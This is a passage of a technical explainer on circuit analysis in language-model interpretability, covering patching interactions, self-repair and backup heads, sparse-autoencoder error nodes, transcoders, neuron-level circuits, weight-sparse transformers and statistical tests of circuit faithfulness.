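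Ranking heads by denoising instead would miss most of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, because they have almost no pure effect. They pass other heads information about where the repeated name is, so restoring one of them does little in a run where the other heads are processing a sentence with no repeated name. Noising ranks all nine of these heads among the top 26, whereas denoising ranks only head 5.5 there, at 19th.

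Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When the counterfactual swaps the two names, the interactions nearly vanish and the rankings agree, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. These heads contribute almost entirely through interactions, so a comparison that suppresses interactions hides them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that experimenters should report the interaction as a finding about the mechanism. Only a search over combinations is guaranteed to account for the interaction, and such a search is infeasible for large models.

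Interactions also arise *between* patched parts. If patching $A$ and $B$ separately causes drops of $n_A$ and $n_B$, patching both causes a drop of $n_A + n_B + x_{AB}$, where $x_{AB}$ is the cross-interaction. This sign convention is the opposite of the one above. For the two paths into $f_1$, $x_{AB}$ is −2, because 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. For the inputs to $g$, it is +1. Each group of three or more parts can add its own term.

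These interaction terms can be larger than the effects an experimenter set out to measure. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, replacing the 118 heads outside it lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's outputs have been replaced, those 118 heads push the model towards the wrong name, so replacing their outputs too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. A faithfulness score measures only the effect of replacing them while the circuit is intact.

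### Majority votes

A set of paths can reproduce a behaviour without including everything that produces it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with a network that decides by a majority vote among identical parts.

Suppose five voters decide the output by majority, and all vote yes on the reference and no on the counterfactual. If the hypothesis is that three of them are important, the experimenter patches the other two, the vote is still three to two for yes, and the output doesn't change. The average unexplained effect is zero, so the hypothesis scores 100%. All ten possible sets of three voters pass this way. A hypothesis that includes all five also scores 100%, but experimenters normally prefer the smaller set.

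Testing the five voters separately doesn't reveal that their majority vote determines the output. Patching one voter leaves four votes for yes, so the output doesn't change. Restoring one voter in the counterfactual run gives one vote against four, so the output doesn't change there either. Noising and denoising therefore both give an effect of 0, and the interaction between one voter and the rest is 0 − 0 = 0. Patching two voters at a time also has no effect. The effect first appears when three are patched together, as a cross-interaction among the whole group.

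Real networks are unlikely to contain exact votes, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which several correlated heuristics feed a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. If each of five heuristics adds 3 to the sigmoid's input on the reference and subtracts 3 on the counterfactual, the input with all five intact is 15 and the output is almost exactly 1. Switching one heuristic to its counterfactual value lowers the input to 9 and the output to 0.9999, and switching two lowers them to 3 and 0.95. A hypothesis that includes only three of the heuristics therefore scores nearly as well as one that includes all five. For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues advise reading their metric as a measure of sufficiency, not completeness.

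### Two rocks and a boulder

Philosophers had long studied these cases, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) brought two of the problems they found to interpretability. Both concern the idea that C causes E if E would not have happened without C, which is roughly what an ablation tests.

*Overdetermination* occurs when an effect has several causes, each enough to produce it alone. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If a rock counts as a cause only when the bottle would have survived without it, neither rock broke the bottle. The function $g$ has the same structure. In a related problem, *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have hit the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller classifies the backup name movers as a case of preemption.

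Dependence also doesn't always carry along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a node in a network can affect a second node that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output. A chain of heavy edges in the Shakespeare model's debugger therefore doesn't show that the first latent in the chain influences the predicted character.

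Mueller expects this to be common, since a later node usually has many inputs and information can take many routes around any one of them. Dependences can be chained safely only through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream, and such bottlenecks are usually too coarse to interpret. But dropping every node that has no effect on the output loses part of the explanation. In Pythia-70M, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a latent that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no inputs to that latent to explain how the model computes the item. When Mueller searched again using the latent's activation as the metric, the new circuit ran from latents for particular numbers, through latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences.

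Path patching handles the boulder example well. Let $A$ be 1 if there is a boulder, $B$ be 1 if the hiker ducks, and $C$ be 1 if the hiker survives, with $B = A$ and $C = \max(1 - A, B)$. Removing the boulder from both paths leaves $C$ at 1, so the total effect is zero. If we remove it only from the path through $B$, the hiker faces a boulder without ducking, and $C$ falls to 0. Removing it only from the direct path leaves $C$ at 1. Ducking therefore mattered because of the danger on the direct path, which a test of $A$ as a whole would miss.

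For overdetermination, Mueller recommends using both noising and denoising, more varied data, and searches over sets of parts. Noising and denoising together would be enough for $g$, but not for the five voters. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so most have some effect when tested alone. The clearest known cases involved parts that changed their behaviour after an ablation.

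### Self-repair

Researchers call it *self-repair* when later parts of a model make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022, when removing the three name movers barely changed GPT-2 small's answers. They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a baseball player plays, and compared the drop in the answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to it. If nothing compensated, the drop should have been at least as large as the direct contribution, since replacing a layer's output can also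 disrupt later layers. It was usually smaller. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Researchers found two sources of compensation after ablating an attention layer. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit drops by only 0.3. This could be mistaken for 0.7 units of repair, although no other component has taken over the head's job.

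In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found that self-repair was widespread in later layers but incomplete. It varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. For some heads, the direct contribution to a token's logit was hardly correlated with the effect of removing the head.

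Some of the repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head in the last layer contributes 0.5, and removing it shortens the stream enough to amplify the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though nothing after the head has computed anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned that the figure is rough. Individual neurons also contributed to the repair by subtracting less from the correct token's logit, but different neurons did so on different prompts.

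They thought circuit searches could tolerate this, because the aim is only to find which parts belong in the circuit, and the most important parts stand out even after partial repair. The results for the name circuit partly support this view. Head 9.9 still ranks in the top 26 after losing most of its measured effect, but a backup head ranks only 128th.

### Does anything take over?

The word "backup" suggests a part that does nothing until another fails. Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 by varying how much of a signal they removed. They found one or two neurons in each of four models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that carried about half of the model's judgement on whether a statement was true. They then moved these neurons by degrees from their normal value, $\lambda = 1$, to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, $\lambda = -1$. A dormant backup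 would stay flat and then start to rise at some point. A part that was already pushing back would follow a straight line,

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda ,$$

where $E$ is its contribution to the verdict and $\gamma$ is negative. With an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −3, for example, the part works against the verdict in the intact model ($E = -2$), adds 1 at the midpoint, and adds 4 after a full swap.

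Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted to results at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves could also fit, and the language models were tested on only one kind of question. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because replacing one natural value with another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

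Later parts also oppose earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain self-repair in the name circuit.

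The backup heads in that circuit respond differently to the removal of the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.2 behaves more like a backup, since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

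As a group, though, the backups account for much of the repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups together were not dormant in the intact model, but their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the ablation. Holding them at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response had offset some of the damage. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as would be expected from their individual effects.

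Self-repair also seems to depend on model size, at least for this task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated enough name-copying heads in each of six Pythia models to remove 0.5 units of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. One reason is that heads which suppress the right name cancel about 25% of the logit difference in the smaller model and 5% in the larger, so the smaller model can recover more by reducing that suppression. If the trend continued to tiny models, ablations in them would be especially misleading, but this is a guess because the smallest model in the comparison is nearly 2,000 times the size of the Shakespeare model.

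### Patching sets of paths

Path patching avoids some self-repair by freezing other components. When Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the logits, they froze every other head, so no backup could respond. This let them identify the name movers even though removing those heads changed little. The MLPs and the final normalisation were still recomputed, so excluding their compensation requires freezing them too. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching or frozen normalisation for this reason. The result then measures what the head contributes in the intact model, not how the model would behave without it.

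Redundancy requires patching several paths together. For $g$, patching both inputs reveals the whole effect that the single tests missed. Testing a hypothesis by patching everything outside it is also a test of a set, but the hypothesis that only $u$ matters explains 100% of the effect, and so does the hypothesis that only $v$ matters. Each claim is true as a statement about sufficiency. Exposing the omission takes a completeness test like that of Wang and colleagues. (Cluster resampling deliberately keeps just one of two redundant latents, so it doesn't look for such omissions.)

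It is hard to know which sets to try because there are so many. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Its 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs, and the 262,144 possible edges between two SAEs in the Shakespeare model form about 34 billion pairs.

Gong and colleagues shorten the search by starting from a set of parts already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs per head for each prompt. They also prove that no score based only on a part's activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part, because all three measurements can be identical for the two until another part fails.

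In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when other sets of three heads were removed instead, even though removing them did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The incomplete circuit and the full model responded differently to losing the name movers, and adding the top eight heads to the circuit cut this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The method was much less precise elsewhere. Across 12 tests on several groups of heads, its scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

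The search also needs the right starting set. In the five-voter example, we learn nothing about the other four voters by removing one. Removing two makes each remaining voter decisive, and removing three changes the outcome before the search begins.

Even a complete search over sets doesn't determine how much of the effect belongs to each path. One could average a path's effect over every order in which the paths can be patched. For $f_1$ this gives each path 1 of the 2 units, and for $g$ it gives each input half of the 1 unit. Both splits are equal, even though $f_1$ fails when it loses either path and $g$ works with only one.

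## What do sparse autoencoder latents leave out of the circuit?

Interactions and backups complicate any circuit, but a circuit built from SAE latents also leaves out the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the earlier example, an SAE rebuilt the activation (3, 4.2) as (3, 4), leaving an error of (0, 0.2). A neuron in the next layer that activates only when the second number exceeds 4.1 would respond to the original activation but not to the reconstruction. Patching latents alone can't explain why that neuron activated.

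### Keeping the error as a node

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues write each activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\epsilon$ the reconstruction error. They put the error into the computational graph as a node alongside the latents. The terms add up to exactly $x$, so the full graph computes exactly what the model computes, however poor the SAE is. To patch the error node, the experimenter gives it the error from the counterfactual input.

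They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the counterfactual changes the subject's number. They trained SAEs or used existing ones for the residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs, ranked the nodes with integrated gradients, and mean-ablated every node below a threshold. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance. When the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance.

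This comparison favours the latents, because an error node holds a whole vector and a neuron holds only one number. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs did moderate harm, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be. This makes sense because information missing from the whole residual stream after a layer is lost to every later layer, whereas information missing from one MLP's output may still reach later layers by another route.

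The errors aren't sufficient for the task on their own either. Ablating a few of the circuit's most important nodes eliminated the model's performance even with every error node left in place. The behaviour seems to need both the latents and the errors, so the interactions described in the previous section make it hard to attribute a separate share of the performance to each.

The circuits small enough to label by hand are also far from complete. To get them, the researchers raised the threshold until the Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21. This score excludes the first third of the circuit, where nodes tend to respond to particular words that differed between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

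### What the error contains

Researchers later tested what the residual-stream errors do in Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which calls for a plural verb. When they mean-ablated the errors at the last token in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still ablated, restoring about 25 selected latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85.

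This suggests that the errors in earlier layers help to produce latents in later ones. Several layers may each build part of a feature, which an SAE detects only once it is complete. Alternatively, the errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that the errors act only through those 25 latents, because restoring a late cross-section of a circuit can bring the behaviour back whatever happened before it.

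The same researchers found that average faithfulness hid many failures. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 on average, but on many sentences the full model hardly preferred the right verb, so the score involved dividing by a number close to zero. When they kept only the 16,433 sentences out of 50,538 on which the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of those sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. (Marks and colleagues average before dividing, so their own scores are less exposed to this problem.)

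### Circuits that omit the most important latent

Even when an SAE has learned the latents a model uses, a circuit can leave out the one that matters most on a particular input. One test used Gemma 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 5. The prompts gave the first letters of two words, such as "Tartan" and "Mirth", and then asked for the first letter of a word like "Elephant", so the answer was always "E". The metric was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. The researchers estimated each latent's effect by multiplying its value by the slope of the metric with respect to that latent.

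Across 5,000 prompts, two latents had average effects about ten times as large as any other latent's. A circuit with a strict threshold would keep those two and ablate the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different latent had the largest effect, so the circuit would leave out the most important latent for those prompts.

*Feature absorption*, a known flaw of SAEs, probably doesn't explain most of the missing latents. In feature absorption, the sparsity penalty favours using one latent instead of two, so a latent for "elephant" may also encode that the word starts with "E", leaving the general "starts with E" latent inactive. The directions of the two latents should then overlap, but the missing latents mostly pointed in directions unrelated to the main ones. Their cosine similarity with either main latent exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of the failures,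 compared with nearly a quarter for latents in general. The researchers suggested that the missing latents might act as backups but did not test this. They also identified the failures from estimated effects without running the two-latent circuit, so the 20% isn't a measured error rate.

### Graphs that don't explain the prediction

A circuit can include the right latents and still explain little. Researchers replicated the method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 small, building latent graphs for individual prompts and asking whether each step back through the graph made the prediction easier to understand. They estimated each latent's effect on the loss from its value and gradient, kept the latents with the largest effects in each sublayer, and corrected each edge to exclude effects that passed through other latents.

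As a check, they used the prompt "Copyright (C", where earlier work had found latents for words beginning with "C" that persisted from layer to layer. The new graph recovered one of these. The explanations were much less successful:

| Prompt | GPT-2's top prediction | What the most important final latent promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
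| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

The researchers counted only the parenthesis and "question" latents as matching the prediction, and even for those two, the edges did not help explain the predictions. The three strongest inputs to each were a latent for casual exclamations and two latents with no clear meaning. The exclamation latent and one of the unclear latents were the same for both predictions.

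A circuit adds edges to a list of latents, but here the edges added almost nothing a person could use. The sample was small, with five prompts and one final latent per prompt, and a graph can be causally accurate without being readable. The researchers concluded that approximations made separately at each layer probably can't be combined into full explanations, and that the latents should span several layers.

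### A connection that holds for one input

Connections between latents are also hard to interpret because many pass through an MLP, whose response to one latent depends on all the others that are active. Suppose the MLP has a single neuron, the function $\max(0, u - 4)$ from the toy network, and an upstream latent for Polish surnames adds 2 to $u$. On an input where other latents add 5, the neuron outputs 3. It would output 1 without the surname latent, so the connection contributes 2. On an input where the other latents add only 1, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the surname latent, so the connection contributes nothing.

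In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that patching on one input can't show how latents interact on other inputs. For example, it may show that the Polish-surname latent activates a latent after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many inputs gives the typical strength of the connection but hides how important it is on any particular input. Jacobian SAEs reduce the number of strong connections, but each slope is still specific to one input.

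A *transcoder* addresses this by replacing the MLP itself. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, using a wide layer in which few latents are active. If latent $i$ in one layer's transcoder has the value $z_i$ and the output direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later transcoder has the input direction $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

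$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, $z_i = 3$ always adds 1.5 to the input of latent $j$. Whether $j$ activates also depends on its other inputs. The formula covers only the direct route through the residual stream, and influence through the layers in between is represented as a chain of separate edges. In the Shakespeare model's debugger, however, one edge can combine four routes.

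Dunefsky and colleagues tested how far they could interpret a transcoder latent in GPT-2 small without seeing the text that activated it. They traced its circuit back to latents for semicolons, years, opening parentheses and surnames, and predicted that it would respond to semicolons in academic citations. It did, in passages such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Transcoder latents were also about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blinded comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

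They then returned to MLP 10 in the greater-than circuit and zeroed all but a chosen number of its neurons or transcoder latents. When they kept fewer than 24, the latents preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the output for every year about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP, because a transcoder has an approximation error, as an SAE does. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can trace what a head moves but can't explain why the head attends where it does.

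### The greater-than circuit with cross-layer latents

Each latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads the input of one MLP and writes to the outputs of that MLP and every later one, so a single latent can represent a feature that the model builds up over several layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests this design on GPT-2 small. The transcoder had 49,152 latents per layer, or 589,824 in total, with an L0 of 79. The replacement was far from exact, with a token accuracy of 59%. For individual prompts, the researchers added back the error in each MLP's output, which appears in the graph as error nodes.

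They used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to select latents that contributed strongly to the ten likeliest next tokens. They then measured how each latent affected the logit of every possible year as they varied the starting year. These are some of the latents they found:

| Latent | Starting years that activate it | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly any | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
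| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Above 10, up to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, the opposite of what the task needs |

The graph also showed information flowing from the starting year to the end of the sentence, as Hanna and colleagues had found with path patching. But together the latents look less like a single comparison than the neurons did. The most influential ones favour late years almost regardless of the starting year, so they would promote 62 even after 90. Others work only for a narrow range of starting years, like entries in a lookup table. The latent for even numbers also activates before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", which suggests a more general role in marking contrasts.

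Some of the difference may come from the method. Goodfire selected the latents using one prompt, so latents that work only near 11 were bound to be over-represented. Other prompts presumably have their own latents. They also measured each latent's effect on the logits in isolation, which ignores how latents interact. The result supports the claim that researchers can use cross-layer latents to find relevant parts of a known circuit with little manual work. It doesn't establish that the model uses a lookup table, since the latents belong to a second network that imitates the model.

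Cross-layer latents haven't fully removed input dependence either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* notes that the fixed weights between these latents are quite noisy, so researchers still have to trace one prompt at a time to get a clean circuit.

### Going back to neurons

The model's own neurons have no reconstruction error, but their poor result in *Sparse Feature Circuits* seemed to rule them out. Arora and colleagues showed in 2026 that this result depended on which values were treated as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. There is no similar pressure for features to align with individual entries of the output.

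In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from output entries to neurons made the subject-verb circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way of ranking the nodes, closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. It holds parts of the nonlinear operations, such as the attention weights, at their values for the current input before calculating gradients, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. The test ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons aren't a complete account of the task.

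The edges were much less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. Edge scores that excluded routes through intermediate MLPs gave better circuits than scores that included them, which supports the case for measuring direct effects separately. On a question that requires going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups. Scaling the activations of five of these groups changed the model's answer. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

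*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field abandoned neurons for the wrong reason. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition in an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined the example, found no later neuron that read out that combination of neurons, and concluded that the network wasn't storing a car feature there. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer design features but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none originally.

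In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes many apparent oddities to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

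Others were less persuaded. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. The technical companion by Tigges and colleagues gave firmer evidence on sparsity. According to inneratom-ai, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the loss by 2.9%, but all the measurements came from one model. Sparsity also doesn't make a circuit small, because keeping 320 neurons in each of many layers still leaves thousands per token.

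Anthropic's case for neurons is based on what neurons write to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its output is the same each time, even though the neuron looks polysemantic from a list of the texts that activate it. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. This matters for path patching because an edge can skip many layers. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so single-neuron patches would miss much of the mechanism.

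Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as practical tools in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Useful detectors don't require a complete circuit. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from the long-term aim of full decomposition towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

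### Training the model to have fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model whose own parts are easy to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2025, describes such models. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to just a few entries of the residual stream. Sparsity also gives the residual stream natural axes, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer, because almost any rotation would replace the zeros with small nonzero weights.

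The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below 0.15 with all other nodes fixed at their mean values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

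The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine that the circuit uses.

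A circuit for closing nested lists estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make the model close too many lists, and a very long list should dilute the average and make it close too few. The model made both mistakes. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a faithfulness score on the original examples, because the researchers derived these predictions from the circuit and they could have been wrong.

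Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

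The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quote. But each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the bridges reintroduce the approximation error.

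### Which problems remain in a tiny model

Measuring effects exactly takes little compute in the 216,000-parameter Shakespeare model. An experimenter can patch the same connection at thousands of positions in the training text and record how its strength varies, which would show whether a result from one prompt is typical. The connection still has no single strength for all inputs, because even small MLPs are nonlinear.

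Lai and colleagues' debugger also avoids the failure seen with words starting with "E", because it builds a circuit for one prompt at a time and so never discards a latent for being unimportant on other prompts. But combining those circuits into a claim about a general behaviour would bring the problem back.

The debugger has no node for the SAEs' reconstruction error, which is sometimes large enough to exceed the allowed KL divergence by itself. With five SAEs and a three-character prompt, one error node per SAE per character would add only 15 nodes. The experimenter could then compare the circuit with and without them to see how much of each prediction depends on something that no latent represents.

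Neurons would be a practical alternative to latents in a model this size. If its MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2 small, it has 1,024 neurons, fewer than the 2,560 latents in a set of five SAEs with 512 each. It is much less certain that those neurons would be interpretable. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image models represented broader categories rather than unrelated mixtures, but cites a 2023 study of a one-layer language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs, in which one set of values scales another, may encourage sparse neurons, but a GPT-2-style model doesn't use these designs.

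Weight-sparse training would produce a new Shakespeare model with simpler circuits, which would not necessarily be the circuits in the original. The extra computation matters least here, since even 1,000 times the computation for a tiny model is modest.

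## Does a faithful circuit show how the model produces the behaviour?

Suppose an experimenter has a circuit with no missing latents or neurons, and it keeps 95% of the behaviour when everything outside it carries counterfactual values. It is tempting to say that this circuit is how the model does the task. That conclusion takes several steps:

1. The behaviour survives after the experimenter patches everything outside the circuit.
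2. The circuit is therefore enough to produce the behaviour on the tested inputs.
3. The model relies on this circuit when it runs normally.
4. The circuit works the same way across the task's inputs and belongs to this task in particular.
5. No other circuit explains the behaviour equally well.
6. The circuit's parts compute what the experimenter thinks they compute.

A high faithfulness score supports the claim that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, though the score depends on the replacement values and the metric. Any further claim about how the model produces the behaviour needs other evidence. For example, if five components decide the output by majority vote, a circuit with only three of them passes the patching test perfectly, even though all five contribute to the output in the full model.

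Researchers use six criteria to check the later steps, and a circuit can meet any one of them while the larger conclusion is false:

| Criterion | Test | Possible problem after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Patch everything outside the circuit. The behaviour should survive. | Other parts may do the same job in parallel. |
| Necessity | Patch the circuit. The behaviour should fail. | The model may need these parts for every task. |
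| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model. Both should respond alike. | Nobody can try every set of parts. |
| Minimality | Remove each edge in turn. The circuit should get worse each time. | A different circuit may be just as small. |
| Consistency | Find a circuit for each input. The same parts should recur. | The recurring parts may be general machinery. |
| Specificity | Remove the circuits for other tasks. This should do less damage. | The experimenter may still misread what the parts do. |

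### Statistical tests of circuit claims

A faithfulness score of 87% or 95% doesn't show whether a circuit matches the model closely enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced this judgement with three statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and checks for evidence against it.

The *equivalence* test compares the circuit with the full model one input at a time. If $s_C$ and $s_M$ are their scores on a random input, an ideal circuit should win about as often as it loses:

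$$\left| P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The *independence* test removes the circuit and compares the damaged model's scores with the intact model's. If the damaged model still tends to do better on the sentences where the intact model does better, some of the relevant information has survived. The *minimality* test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how large a change to expect from an edge that does nothing useful. The circuit fails if removing one of its own edges has no more effect than that.

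Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled transformers, whose circuits are known, and to four published circuits from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

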